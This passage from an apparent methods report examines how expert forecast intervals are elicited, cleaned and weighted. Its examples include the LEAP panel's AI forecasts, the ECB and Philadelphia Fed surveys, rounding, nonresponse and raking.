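McKenzie and colleagues tested whether specialists give better ranges than non-specialists by asking 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on the same 40 quantities. Twenty concerned the technology industry and 20 the university. Each group was therefore expert on half of the questions and inexperienced on the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups.

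When the answers were percentages, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, which almost cancelled out the advantage. When the answers were quantities such as numbers of people or dollars, the experts did somewhat better, with 43% coverage against 36%. Much of that gap came from the students, who set narrow intervals for technology questions whose answers ran into the billions.

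Neither group was confused about what 90% meant, because the instructions told participants to expect about four misses in 40 questions. Professional forecasters have done little better in their own work. McKenzie and colleagues cite a comparison of exchange-rate forecasts made a day and a week ahead, in which the 90% intervals of both experts and well-informed novices contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

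Organisers should therefore recruit experts for their better central estimates and narrower ranges, and measure calibration separately. Readers may well expect experts to be better calibrated than they are. In a second experiment, 136 students predicted that experts' 90% intervals would contain the truth about 75% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices was much closer, at 48% compared with an actual 41%.

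### Interviews and online forms

Panels usually collect their answers online, but the older method is an interview with a trained analyst, who can ask what would have to happen for the outcome to fall outside the expert's range. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, compared the two methods using studies of future energy costs. They converted 19 studies to common units, covering 215 experts' estimates for nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture in 2030. They dropped three studies from the analysis because the policy conditions weren't clear.

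One study measured each expert's uncertainty as the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles divided by the median. Ranges were 33% wider in interviews than in online or postal surveys, after allowing for the technology, the expert's employer and region, and the assumed level of research funding. For example, if an expert filling in a form gives a median cost of $80 per megawatt-hour and a range of $60 to $120, the width is $60, or 0.75 of the median. A range one third wider would span $80, equal to the median.

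Most of the extra width came from the lower bound. Experts in interviews gave lower 10th percentiles, meaning cheaper outcomes if the technology had a breakthrough, while their 90th percentiles showed no consistent difference. In the example, the interviewed expert might say $40 to $120. The lower 10th percentiles could mean that an interviewer's questions help people imagine a breakthrough, but Nemet and colleagues point out that experts who agree to a long interview may already have been thinking about more ways for the technology to develop.

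Each study used only interviews or only remote answers, so other differences between the studies, such as the background information they gave experts, may explain part of the gap. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) reports that an earlier analysis of three nuclear studies by the same researchers had found *narrower* ranges in interviews. Because the forecasts were for 2030, nobody could check whether the wider ranges were better calibrated.

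A controlled experiment at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, dealt with both weaknesses. In *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019) asked students to forecast things they knew about, such as waiting times at the campus library and the audience for a new season of *Game of Thrones*. They interviewed 39 students, gave 34 others an online form with the same 20 questions, and later checked the forecasts against the outcomes. On the seven questions they could compare directly, the 90% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time in interviews and 49% online. The differences in accuracy and in interval width were both well within chance. The typical interview took 90 minutes, and the typical online session took 36.

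For eight of the other 13 questions, the true value lay outside the scale that the online form first displayed. Participants could extend the scale, but their answers were still biased towards it. Four of those eight questions showed a scale in minutes when the true answer was less than four minutes. In her thesis on the same experiment, Cruickshank found that the interviews gave more accurate answers on all eight. The two methods therefore performed equally well only on questions where the organisers had happened to display a suitable scale. The organisers learned the true values within months and could then tell which scales were unsuitable. The organisers of a panel on AI in 2040 might not find out for years, and in the meantime they would mistake the effect of their scale for expert opinion.

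Baker and colleagues suggest asking for the panelist's own low and high values before drawing a scale around them. They also recommend letting panelists choose the units and checking the early answers for signs of misunderstanding. Interviewing everyone on a large standing panel isn't practical. At 90 minutes each, interviewing LEAP's 339 experts would take more than 500 hours per wave. Interviewing five or ten of them before each wave would be feasible and could catch a misleading scale or an ambiguous definition in time to fix it.

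### 50% intervals or wider ones

Organisers also have to choose how much probability the interval should contain. People tend to do better with narrow central intervals than with wide ones. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and Du (2007) in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were well calibrated and 50% intervals were too wide. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which auditors estimated account balances. Their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide, but their 98% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true balance 93% of the time. The researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, which may be why the auditors did so well.

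*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes people's general tendency to place their extreme quantiles too close to the centre, which produces the narrow ranges. A panelist's good record with 50% intervals is therefore weak evidence that their 95th percentile would be sensible.

Quartiles also barely constrain the tails. Suppose again that one person's quartiles for AI investment in 2030 match LEAP's medians of $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. If the upper half of her distribution followed a lognormal curve, her 95th percentile would be about $740 billion. With a fatter-tailed curve (Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, applied to the logarithm), it would be about $1.2 trillion. Both curves fit the median and upper quartile exactly, so any figure for the tail comes from the analyst's choice of curve. This matters most to someone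 planning for extreme outcomes, such as an electricity company worried about a sudden rise in demand from data centres.

Analysts also need fewer outcomes to detect general overprecision when intervals are wide. The last column below shows roughly how many independent outcomes they need for an 80% chance of detecting a panelist whose intervals are all two thirds as wide as they should be, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated panelist. The figures are for forecast errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero.

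| Stated probability | Her actual coverage | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | about 70 |
| 80% | 61% | about 35 |
| 90% | 73% | about 30 |

The 50% intervals need twice as many outcomes because even a calibrated panelist misses half the time, so luck can hide a larger shortfall in coverage. But they are better at revealing estimates that consistently run too high or too low. Over 40 outcomes, calibrated 50% intervals should have about ten misses on each side, so a split of 17 to 3 would stand out. Calibrated 90% intervals should have only two on each side, too few to reveal anything but a severe bias.

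For forecasts of AI and other technologies, the most useful compromise is to ask for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, with the outer two on separate screens. Each outcome then tests both a 50% and an 80% interval. This adds two numbers per question, or ten to twelve in a LEAP wave of five or six questions if all of them ask for quantities. If the organisers can't ask for that much time, they could collect the outer percentiles only for questions that resolve within a year or two, so that they can soon check them against outcomes.

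## What panelists' bounds look like

An analyst can learn a lot from panelists' bounds before the outcomes are known. The bounds tend to bunch at a few values, such as zero, today's figure or a multiple of five, partly because of what panelists believe and partly because of the form they filled in.

### Floors

Some quantities can't fall below a certain value. In LEAP's first wave, panelists forecast the highest score that any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The survey displayed the record at the time, 19%. Murphy and colleagues raised any forecast below 19% to 19%, because a best score can't fall.

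Suppose a panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 10%, 40% and 70%. The correction changes them to 19%, 40% and 70%, which narrows her 50% interval from 60 points to 51. Her coverage stays the same, because the outcome could not land between 10% and 19%, but her forecasts look sharper than the ones she gave. If her answers had been 5%, 15% and 60%, the correction would also have raised her median, giving 19%, 19% and 60%.

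Raising the number treats everything she put below 19% as a forecast of no progress. If she instead overlooked the record, it is better to discard the impossible part of her distribution and rescale the rest. Assuming she spread her probability evenly between neighboring percentiles, and between the outer percentiles and the limits of 0% and 100%, she put a 32.5% probability on values below 19%. Discarding that share gives new percentiles of about 39%, 60% and 80%. The two repairs differ by 20 points at both the lower bound and the median, so it is worth asking her what she meant.

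To find a floor effect, an analyst compares the number of lower bounds exactly at the floor with the number at each value just above it. This requires the raw answers, because in the cleaned LEAP data a panelist who typed 19% looks the same as one who typed 10%. A genuine 25th percentile of 19% is a sensible answer. It means that the panelist sees at least a 25% chance of no improvement, but it doesn't show whether that chance is 25% or 45%. The analyst could find out by asking her for the probability that the record stays the same.

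Bounds of zero need similar care. Taken literally, a 25th percentile of 0% for the share of work hours that AI assists means there is at least a 25% chance that nobody uses AI at work. A panelist who gives that answer more likely means "hardly any".

### Displayed baselines

A figure shown in a survey can affect answers even when it doesn't set a minimum. LEAP's question about work hours showed an estimate of 2%, which economists have since revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

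An error of this kind probably matters most for the lower bound, because a panelist sets it by imagining that little changes from today's value. Suppose she is 75% sure that AI use will at least double by 2030. If she believes it is 2% today, she gives 4% as her 25th percentile. If she knew it was actually 4.1%, she would give about 8%. The wrong baseline has therefore led her to report a 25% chance that use will be no higher than it already was. Her upper bound depends more on how many jobs AI could help with, which she can't judge well from current use. But if she calculates all her percentiles as multiples of the baseline, the error moves her upper bound the most.

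The median expert's 25th percentile was 9%, which is 4.5 times the figure panelists were shown but only 2.2 times the revised figure. Nobody measured how much higher the lower bounds would have been if panelists had seen the revised figure, and we can't work it out from the published answers. If the institute repeats the question with the revised figure and the lower bounds rise, two years of news about AI could explain the rise equally well. A cleaner test would show a random half of the panel a single figure and the other half the full range of estimates.

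### Probability in an open-ended bin

Surveys that use bins have a different problem at the edges. The lowest bin for economic growth in the ECB's survey is open-ended, covering any rate below −1%. This hardly matters in ordinary times. The ECB's *Euro area* data page shows that in early 2025 forecasters gave growth below −1% an average probability of only 1.41% for a period ending 15 months after the survey began.

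In the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, all 57 forecasters put some probability in the bin. Manzan reports in *Are Professional Forecasters Bayesian?* that 54 of them split their probability between it and the bins above, and the other three put 100% in it. The survey used different bins the next quarter.

A forecaster might put 60% probability below −1%, 20% between −1% and −0.5%, 15% between −0.5% and 0%, and 5% just above zero. If she spreads her probability evenly within each bin, her 75th percentile is about −0.6% and her 90th is about −0.2%. But her median could be −1.5% or −6%, because her answers show only that it lies below −1%. The same is true of her 10th and 25th percentiles. In general, an analyst cannot locate any quantile whose probability is smaller than the share in the open bottom bin. An analyst can spot the problem quickly by adding up the probability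 in the outer bins in each wave.

Analysts usually close an open bin by assuming an endpoint. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, make the bin twice as wide as the others, so the lowest bin in the ECB's growth question ends at about −2%. In early 2009, one of the 57 forecasters gave a 50% probability to growth below −1% and 50% to growth between −1% and 2%, with a point forecast of −2.5%. Under this rule, that point forecast falls outside the forecaster's own distribution, whose mean can't be lower than about −1.1%.

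Manzan instead replaces the answers with a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line. Its upper end *b* is the top of the highest bin that the forecaster used, its peak *c* is the point forecast, and its lower end *a* is chosen so that the probability below −1% equals the stated probability *p*. When the point forecast is below −1%, this gives

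*a* = *b* − (1 + *b*)² / [(1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*)]

For the forecaster above, *a* = 2 − 9 / (0.5 × 4.5), or −2%. That is higher than the peak of −2.5%, so no such triangle exists. In such cases, Manzan treats the point forecast as the 20th percentile instead of the peak, which moves the lower end to −4.75%. Reasonable analysts can therefore place the bottom of this forecaster's range at either −2% or −4.75%.

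Manzan assumes a symmetric triangle, centred on the point forecast and ending at −1%, for the three forecasters who put all their probability in the open bin. A forecaster who predicted −1.5% would get a range from −2% to −1%, and one who predicted −4% would get a range from −7% to −1%. The apparent sixfold difference in their uncertainty would come entirely from the assumption.

These repairs can change a study's conclusions. Manzan's measure of how much forecasters learned from one quarter to the next dropped sharply in early 2009, but the drop disappeared with the repaired distributions. In the US survey, where nobody put 100% in an open bin, the repair made little difference.

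An open top bin causes the same problem when inflation rises above the highest closed bin. The outer bins are the first thing to check when using density forecasts from 2020, when output collapsed, or from 2021 to 2023, when inflation surged.

### Round numbers

Professional forecasters tend to give round numbers. The Philadelphia Fed asks its panelists how likely output is to fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. In *Rounding of probability forecasts*, Clements (2008) examined 1,969 sets of answers that 73 regular panelists gave between 1981 and 2005. Around 90% of the probabilities were multiples of five, and over half were multiples of ten. For the current quarter, 30% were zero.

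A panelist who reports a zero chance may believe the chance is as high as 2.5% if she rounds to the nearest five, 5% if she rounds to the nearest ten, or 25% if she only ever answers 0, 50 or 100. Clements narrowed these ranges by looking at each panelist's whole record, since someone who has once answered 7% can't always be rounding to tens. If each panelist follows one rule throughout, nearly all of them were rounding to the nearest five or not rounding at all. That is a strong assumption, because a panelist might think carefully about the difference between 5% and 7% when a recession looms, yet write zero in a boom without much thought.

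Rounding is just as common in full density forecasts. Glas and Hartmann found that 74% to 79% of the distributions in the ECB and Philadelphia surveys from 1999 to 2017 consisted mostly of multiples of 5%. Forecasters who rounded used about four bins on average, and the others used about twice as many. The rounders' distributions had about half the variance, which makes an interval about 29% narrower if the distributions have the same shape. If the non-rounders' distributions were bell curves and their 80% intervals were calibrated, intervals 29% narrower would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time.

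Rounding itself explains only a small part of this gap. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability over seven bins as 1%, 9%, 21%, 38%, 21%, 9% and 1%. Rounding each number to the nearest five gives 0%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%, which empties both outer bins but lowers the variance by only 9%. Glas and Hartmann rounded the real unrounded forecasts in the same way and found that the variance fell by 7% to 11%, far short of a half, so people who round must also differ in some other way.

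The panelists who round their probabilities may be the ones who rely on judgement. In autumn 2008 the ECB sent its panelists a questionnaire about their methods. *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey* (Meyler and Rubene, 2009) reports that judgement played a key role, particularly in the probability distributions. Glas and Hartmann note that 79% of respondents based their probabilities on judgement and 21% on a model or formula. In the same quarter, an average of 21% of the distributions were unrounded. The matching percentages are suggestive, but the individual questionnaires aren't public, so nobody outside the ECB can check whether the same people are in both groups.

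A model fills in the small probabilities at the edges of a distribution automatically, whereas a person working by hand has to think of them. *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (De Vincent-Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) lists four variables for which the survey asks for distributions at six horizons, so a panelist may have to fill in up to 24 distributions in one sitting.

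Another theory is that people round to show that they are unsure, but the evidence is mixed. Clements's 2008 study found more rounding at longer horizons, which fits the theory. But Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, found little association between how much panelists rounded and how uncertain their own density forecasts were, although one of his models gave the theory some support. When Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked German households why they rounded, only 14% mentioned uncertainty. Most said they wanted to simplify their answers or the round number was what they really expected. Households may not resemble professional forecasters, but an analyst shouldn't treat every 10% as a sign of uncertainty.

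#### Which group is better calibrated?

Glas and Hartmann compared the two groups by dividing each forecaster's average squared error by the average variance of her distributions. A ratio of one means her errors were about as large as she expected, and a higher ratio means she was overprecise. At horizons of a year or more, the non-rounders' ratios were much closer to one. Their forecasts were no more accurate than the rounders', so the difference came from their wider distributions. Close to the target date, the difference in ratios largely disappeared, and both groups often expected larger errors than they made.

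Glas and Hartmann suggest measuring uncertainty from the unrounded forecasts alone. That would discard about three quarters of the answers, and it wouldn't make the remaining panelists representative. But their results are a good reason to track the share of rounders over time. In the ECB survey, the share of unrounded distributions rose from 5–15% in the early years to 30–45% recently. If non-rounders have twice the variance of rounders, an increase in their share from 10% to 40% raises the panel's average variance by 27%, even if nobody has become less certain about the economy.

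Some forecasters round in some survey waves but not in others. For ECB inflation forecasts at the longest horizon, non-rounders used about four more bins than rounders. When Glas and Hartmann compared each forecaster's responses only with its own in other waves, the gap was still about three bins. But the forecaster is usually an institution, so a new employee or a new model could explain both the extra bins and the unrounded numbers.

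#### When two answers disagree

Rounding can also make a panelist appear to contradict herself. Suppose output will have fallen in the fourth quarter if growth for the year is below 4.2%, and she puts 10% on growth of 3% to 4%, 50% on 4% to 5%, and 40% on 5% to 6%. Her distribution implies a chance of a fall between 10% and 60%, depending on how much of the middle 50% she puts below 4.2%. If she directly reports a 5% chance of a fall, her answers are inconsistent. In Clements's 2008 study, over a third of the direct answers were too low to fit the distribution.

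Clements (2011) returned to this mismatch in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Rounding on the SPF Probabilities*, and Glas and Hartmann cite that paper as evidence that rounding explains part of it. The part that rounding doesn't explain matters to anyone who uses the tails, because the same panelist may give a bad outcome different probabilities depending on the question.

There seems to be no comparable study of percentile answers like LEAP's, where panelists round the values instead of the probabilities. Rounding 9%, 18% and 28% to 10%, 20% and 30% widens the interval by one point. Rounding to the nearest 5% would distort answers more for a quantity near 1%, such as AI's share of US electricity use when LEAP asked about it, because the lowest available answers would be 0% and 5%.

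### The same number of bins, whatever their width

Bin width itself affects measured uncertainty. In early 2014 the Philadelphia Fed halved the width of its inflation bins, from about one percentage point to half a point. Panelists who had a fixed range in mind should have used about twice as many bins, but Glas and Hartmann found that the average number rose only from four to five. The range those bins covered therefore shrank from about 4 percentage points to 2.5. Measured uncertainty dropped to about the level in the ECB survey, which already used half-point bins.

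If panelists fill in four or five bins however wide the bins are, the organisers' choice of bin width partly determines the width of the intervals. Doubling every bin's width with the same percentages doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. When Glas and Hartmann applied that calculation to the ECB's growth and inflation forecasts, the forecasters' overprecision shrank to roughly the level in the US survey. They also merged neighbouring ECB bins to test the opposite assumption, that panelists would keep the same range and fill in half as many of the wider bins, but this closed only part of the gap with the US survey.

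The 2014 change wasn't a controlled experiment, and inflation may have become easier to predict around the same time. Still, such a small increase in the number of bins is hard to explain if panelists first decide on a range and then pick the matching bins. An organiser could easily test this by giving two random halves of a panel different bins for one question.

### Lopsided intervals

An interval is lopsided when one bound is further from the median than the other. A simple measure of this is the upper distance divided by the lower one. For private investment in AI in 2030, LEAP's median answers of $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion give 140/85, or about 1.6, so the upper side is longer. For work hours, the answers of 9%, 18% and 28% give 10/9, so the two sides are nearly equal.

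Whether an interval looks lopsided depends on the scale. On a ratio scale, the investment figures are almost balanced, because the median is about 1.5 times the lower figure and the upper figure is about 1.5 times the median. The work-hours figures are the uneven ones on this scale, with the median at twice the lower figure and the upper figure only 1.6 times the median. Someone who expects AI use to compound might have given a higher upper bound, but someone who expects it to level off as it reaches the jobs that suit it best would not.

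Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the figures can't show how lopsided a typical panelist's own interval is. Murphy and colleagues leave even the width of individual panelists' intervals to future work.

Cleaning can also make intervals lopsided. The invented FrontierMath answer of 10%, 40% and 70% was balanced, but correcting its lower bound to 19% leaves 21 points below the middle value and 30 above it. Manzan's repairs likewise produced many lopsided distributions, because they combined a very low point forecast with bins that stopped at −1%. An analyst who wants to know whether panelists see more risk on one side should measure the asymmetry before making any repairs.

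### Crossed percentiles

Percentiles cross when a panelist gives, say, 30% as her 25th percentile and 20% as her median. No set of beliefs fits those numbers. The usual causes are probably typing errors and misread labels. LEAP drops her forecast for that question rather than sorting the numbers into the right order, as some analysts would. If she meant to type 3% and typed 30%, sorting would give her a median of 30% that she never intended. The survey software is supposed to reject crossed answers, but a few get through because panelists can sometimes edit their forecasts after the check.

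LEAP accepts equal percentiles, which can be legitimate. On FrontierMath, a panelist who answers 19%, 19% and 40% sees at least an even chance that the record will stay at 19%. LEAP also accepts answers of 40%, 40% and 40%, although nobody could forecast 2030 that precisely.

A panelist's answers can also conflict across dates. If her median for the FrontierMath record is 60% at the start of 2028 and 50% at the start of 2031, the two answers conflict because a record can't go down. None of the checks that Murphy and colleagues list compares answers across dates, but one would be easy to add for records and running totals.

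### Answers that don't change

Panelists who answer the same question in wave after wave may copy their previous bounds. An analyst can check for this by counting the panelists whose lower bound, median and upper bound are all identical to last time, and comparing the counts in quiet periods with those in periods of major news. LEAP's software also records how long each panelist actively spends on a survey, and an exact repeat is more suspicious after two minutes' work than after forty.

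Repeating an answer isn't always a mistake. A forecast of average growth over the next ten years should rarely change, and even an interval for a fixed date should narrow only slowly. If uncertainty grows with the square root of time, an interval for the end of 2030 should shrink by about 10% between mid-2025 and mid-2026. An interval 20 points wide would become 18 points wide, and a panelist who rounds to the nearest five would not report the change. The real danger is that news moves the likely outcome and the panelist doesn't move her interval, in which case she will miss even if its width was once sensible.

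There seems to be no published count of unchanged bounds for LEAP. When the institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of participants changed their answers by a point or less on the ten-point scale, but that figure includes both identical answers and small revisions. The institute plans to repeat its recurring questions every year, so the data for a count should accumulate gradually.

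### Which answers to repair

LEAP's main cleaning rules deal with answers that couldn't come true, or hardly could:

| Original answer | What LEAP does | Could it have come true? |
|---|---|---|
| A value outside the possible range, such as 110% of work hours | Moves it to the nearest limit | No |
| Crossed percentiles | Drops the panelist's forecast for that question | No |
| A FrontierMath record below 19% | Raises it to 19% | No, if the problems stay the same |
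| A rise of more than 4,000% in the number of jobs in a group of occupations | Lowers it to 4,000% | Hardly |

A 4,000% rise means 41 times as many jobs, so an occupation with four million workers would grow to 164 million, roughly the whole US workforce. Anyone who forecasts a larger rise has almost certainly made a typing error. The FrontierMath rule is slightly less reliable because the question's resolution criteria allow for changes to the problems by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and models could score lower on a revised set.

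Applying that rule to quantities that can fall, such as private investment in AI or the share of work hours that AI assists, would be a mistake. A panelist who sets her lower bound for work hours at 1% may be thinking of a wave of lawsuits or a loss of interest among employers. Raising her bound to today's 4.1% would discard her view that the share could fall, and her interval would no longer contain an outcome of 3%.

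Murphy and colleagues report that their rules changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts, which is more reassuring about the overall results than about any single question. Three waves contained at least 15 questions, so if nearly all the changes were to one question, they could have affected up to about 15% of its answers. Publishing the number of changes for each question and percentile would show whether this happened.

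The 1% also doesn't count answers the institute removed for two other reasons, which the checks in the table might not have caught. The institute excluded people who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote explanations averaging fewer than ten words, which removed two experts and 35 members of the public. It required both because some panelists finish quickly for a good reason, such as skipping questions on which they have inside information. It also dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

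## Missing answers and how to correct for them

An analyst can often repair an impossible answer, but not one that a panelist never gave. Answers go missing in four ways:

- An expert declines to join the panel, or never replies to the invitation.
- A member sits out a wave, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse.
- A panelist takes part in a wave but skips a question, which is item nonresponse.
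- A member leaves for good, which is attrition.

The analyst has the least information about experts who ignored the invitation to join the panel, with only their job titles and lists of publications to use. If a member misses the spring wave, the analyst may have a year of her earlier forecasts, which give some idea of what she would have answered.

### Who joined LEAP

Murphy and colleagues give the size of the full list from which the institute recruited LEAP's experts, and the number on it who completed at least one survey:

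| Field | Experts on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The 7% isn't quite a response rate, because Murphy and colleagues don't say how many of the 4,013 received an invitation. Elsewhere they count 339 participating experts, 59 more than the 7% includes, and don't explain the difference. Some of those 59 may have been recommended by invited experts, who suggested 172 further people. Adding the 172 to the list and counting all 339 participants raises the share only to about 8%.

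The institute's recruiting method also lowered the response rate. It began with 1,773 names and added more when too few people joined. It picked another 20 people at think tanks where 10% or fewer had responded, and another 10 where the rate was between 10% and 20%. This brought in more people from think tanks with low response rates, but it also added many who were unlikely to reply.

Recruitment went much better in LEAP's other two groups. Of 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part. About 1,400 members of the public joined, after the institute invited about 2,600 and then recruited more in groups that were short of people. Most of them had been highly engaged in the institute's earlier projects. LEAP's comparisons of experts with superforecasters therefore cover a small, self-selected share of the experts but nearly all of the invited superforecasters.

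Experts sometimes join in larger proportions. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked 32 experts to help choose research priorities for *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* over two rounds of questions. Fifteen joined, and 12 of those completed the second round. But that was a single small project, while LEAP asks busy people to complete a survey every month for at least three years.

A low recruitment rate does no harm if the people who join think like those who don't. In LEAP, the two groups differed in at least two ways that could matter. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Taken at face value, these figures mean that experts with ties to the movement were about 2.4 times as likely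 to take part as other experts, and lab staff were about 0.4 times as likely as experts who worked elsewhere.

Those ratios are rough because the shares of invitees describe the institute's first list, while the respondents include people it found later. The institute also used a deliberately broad definition of a tie to Effective Altruism, which covered anyone working on AI safety or catastrophic risks. On other measures, the respondents were much closer to the invitees. Half had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees, and the most-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited.

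### Missed waves and lost members

The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell 23% between the first and second waves, but only 4% between the second and third, so about 74 experts completed the third survey for every 100 who completed the first. The later drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy experts. This pattern is common in panels because people who joined without much enthusiasm leave early, and those who remain are more committed.

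The fall in completions can differ from attrition, the number of members who leave for good. If ten members leave and six others return after missing a wave, completions fall by only four. An organiser also needs a rule for deciding when someone has left. The company behind one British panel removes people who don't respond six times in a row.

The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of the first and eighth waves, which covered 264 experts and superforecasters, gives an idea of how many people dropped out later. Only 399 people in those two groups completed any of the first three waves, so at most 399 completed the first. At least 66% of those who completed the first wave were therefore still answering in spring 2026, which is respectable for such a long survey.

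Losses at each stage of a panel multiply. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis, 2025) reports the rates for the British panel, which draws its members at random from the general population. In its largest round of recruitment, 10% of the people approached completed a first survey, and 85.5% of those agreed to join. On average, half of the members invited to a later survey completed it. Multiplying the three rates gives about 4%. The result is similar for LEAP. If 7% of the experts on the list took part, and about 26% fewer completed the third survey than the first, about 5% of the list answered in the third wave.

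Kostadintcheva and colleagues also found, in data on 11,976 people, that members were more likely to miss a survey for the first time if earlier ones had been long, if they had enjoyed them less, or if more days had passed since the last invitation. Nobody assigned survey lengths at random, and experts may not behave like the general public, but the results are a reason to keep surveys short and avoid long gaps between them. Murphy and colleagues note that a well-known American opinion panel aims for 10 to 15 minutes per survey, far less than LEAP's 44.

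### Skipped questions

In panels that ask for full distributions, some members return the questionnaire but leave the distribution blank. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines inflation forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's survey from 1992 to 2006. Forecasters gave 4,038 distributions and left 464 blank, or about 10% of the total.

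Each survey asked for two distributions, one for the current year and one for the next. For each year, the published answers and omissions add up to 2,251, which suggests that the totals count returned questionnaires. If so, most of the 464 omissions came from people who answered other parts of the survey, probably including the point forecasts, though the counts don't confirm that. Forecasters omitted 222 distributions for the current year and 242 for the next. If they had mainly been too unsure to answer, they should have omitted many more for the more distant year. The similar numbers suggest that the omissions came mainly from forecasters who don't produce distributions at all or don't want to spend time on them.

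A forecaster who leaves the distribution blank is missing only from the measures of uncertainty. Their point forecast still counts towards the panel's central estimate, so the published central estimate and measure of uncertainty may come from different groups of people. Reporting the number of answers behind each would let readers see this.

LEAP has a less common problem, which is that some members skip questions because they have inside information. An employee of an AI company who knows the next model's test scores could give a narrow and accurate interval, but she leaves the question blank. A correction based on her age or employer will not recover what she knows.

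### When unsure forecasters don't reply

Survey statisticians call answers "missing at random" if, once the analyst has allowed for known characteristics such as age and profession, the chance of a reply doesn't depend on what the reply would have been. Most corrections assume this, but there is evidence against it in the European Central Bank's survey. López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, found that forecasters were less likely to reply when uncertainty about the economy was higher, and described the effect as statistically and economically significant. López-Pérez also found signs that the forecasters who felt most uncertain themselves were less likely to reply.

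If that is right, the panel understates uncertainty when it matters most. Suppose 60 forecasters reply in a normal quarter, half with 80% intervals 2 points wide and half with intervals 4 points wide, so the average width is 3 points. Then a crisis makes everyone's interval 50% wider, which should raise the average to 4.5 points. If 12 of the 30 less certain forecasters don't reply that quarter, the average among the other 48 is only about 4.1 points, a rise of 38% instead of 50%.

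The missing forecasters would also affect tests of calibration. *Overconfident forecasters may be ‘overrepresented’ in ECB survey*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking about the working-paper version of the study, stressed the risk that overconfident people make up too much of the panel. That would follow if the forecasters who don't respond have sensibly wide intervals. But some of them may be less certain than they should be, and losing them would then do less harm to the panel's hit rate. López-Pérez's finding concerns how certain forecasters feel, and testing whether that certainty is justified would require comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

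### Raking

Organisers can correct for some differences between respondents and the wider group by giving more weight to underrepresented people. LEAP uses raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time until the totals match those of the wider group.

In an imaginary panel of 100 respondents, 28 have ties to Effective Altruism and 8 work at top AI labs, as in LEAP. Four belong to both groups. The target shares are 14% for those with Effective Altruism ties and 18% for those at top labs.

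1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. The analyst halves the weights of the 28 people with ties to Effective Altruism, because 14/28 = 0.5, and multiplies everyone else's by 86/72, or about 1.19.
3. The eight lab employees now have a total weight of 6.8. To bring this up to 18, the analyst multiplies their weights by 2.66 and multiplies the others' by 0.88.
4. This has pushed the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism back up to 15.9%, so the analyst repeats steps 2 and 3. After a second round, both shares are within a tenth of a point of their targets.

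| Respondents | Number | Total weight after step 2 | Total weight after step 3 | Final total | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to Effective Altruism, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Tie to Effective Altruism, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| No tie, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| No tie, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |

Each lab employee without a tie to the movement now counts more than eight times as much as someone with a tie who works elsewhere. Such uneven weights make the results less precise. A standard approximation divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 76 here, so an average of these 100 weighted answers is about as precise as an unweighted average of 76 answers.

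LEAP weights its experts by raking on eight characteristics: years of experience, age, ties to Effective Altruism, gender, continent, education, employment at a top lab, and field. In the first wave, this lowered the share with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 12% (the target was 14%) and raised the share from top labs from 8% to 16% (the target was 18%). Raking matches its targets exactly if it runs until the weights stop changing, so the institute may have limited the weights or stopped early.

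One of LEAP's targets gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight, though industry supplied 36% of invitees and policy only 16%. This is a reasonable choice about whose opinion should count, but it means the weighted results represent the fields equally rather than in proportion to the people invited.

#### The assumption behind it

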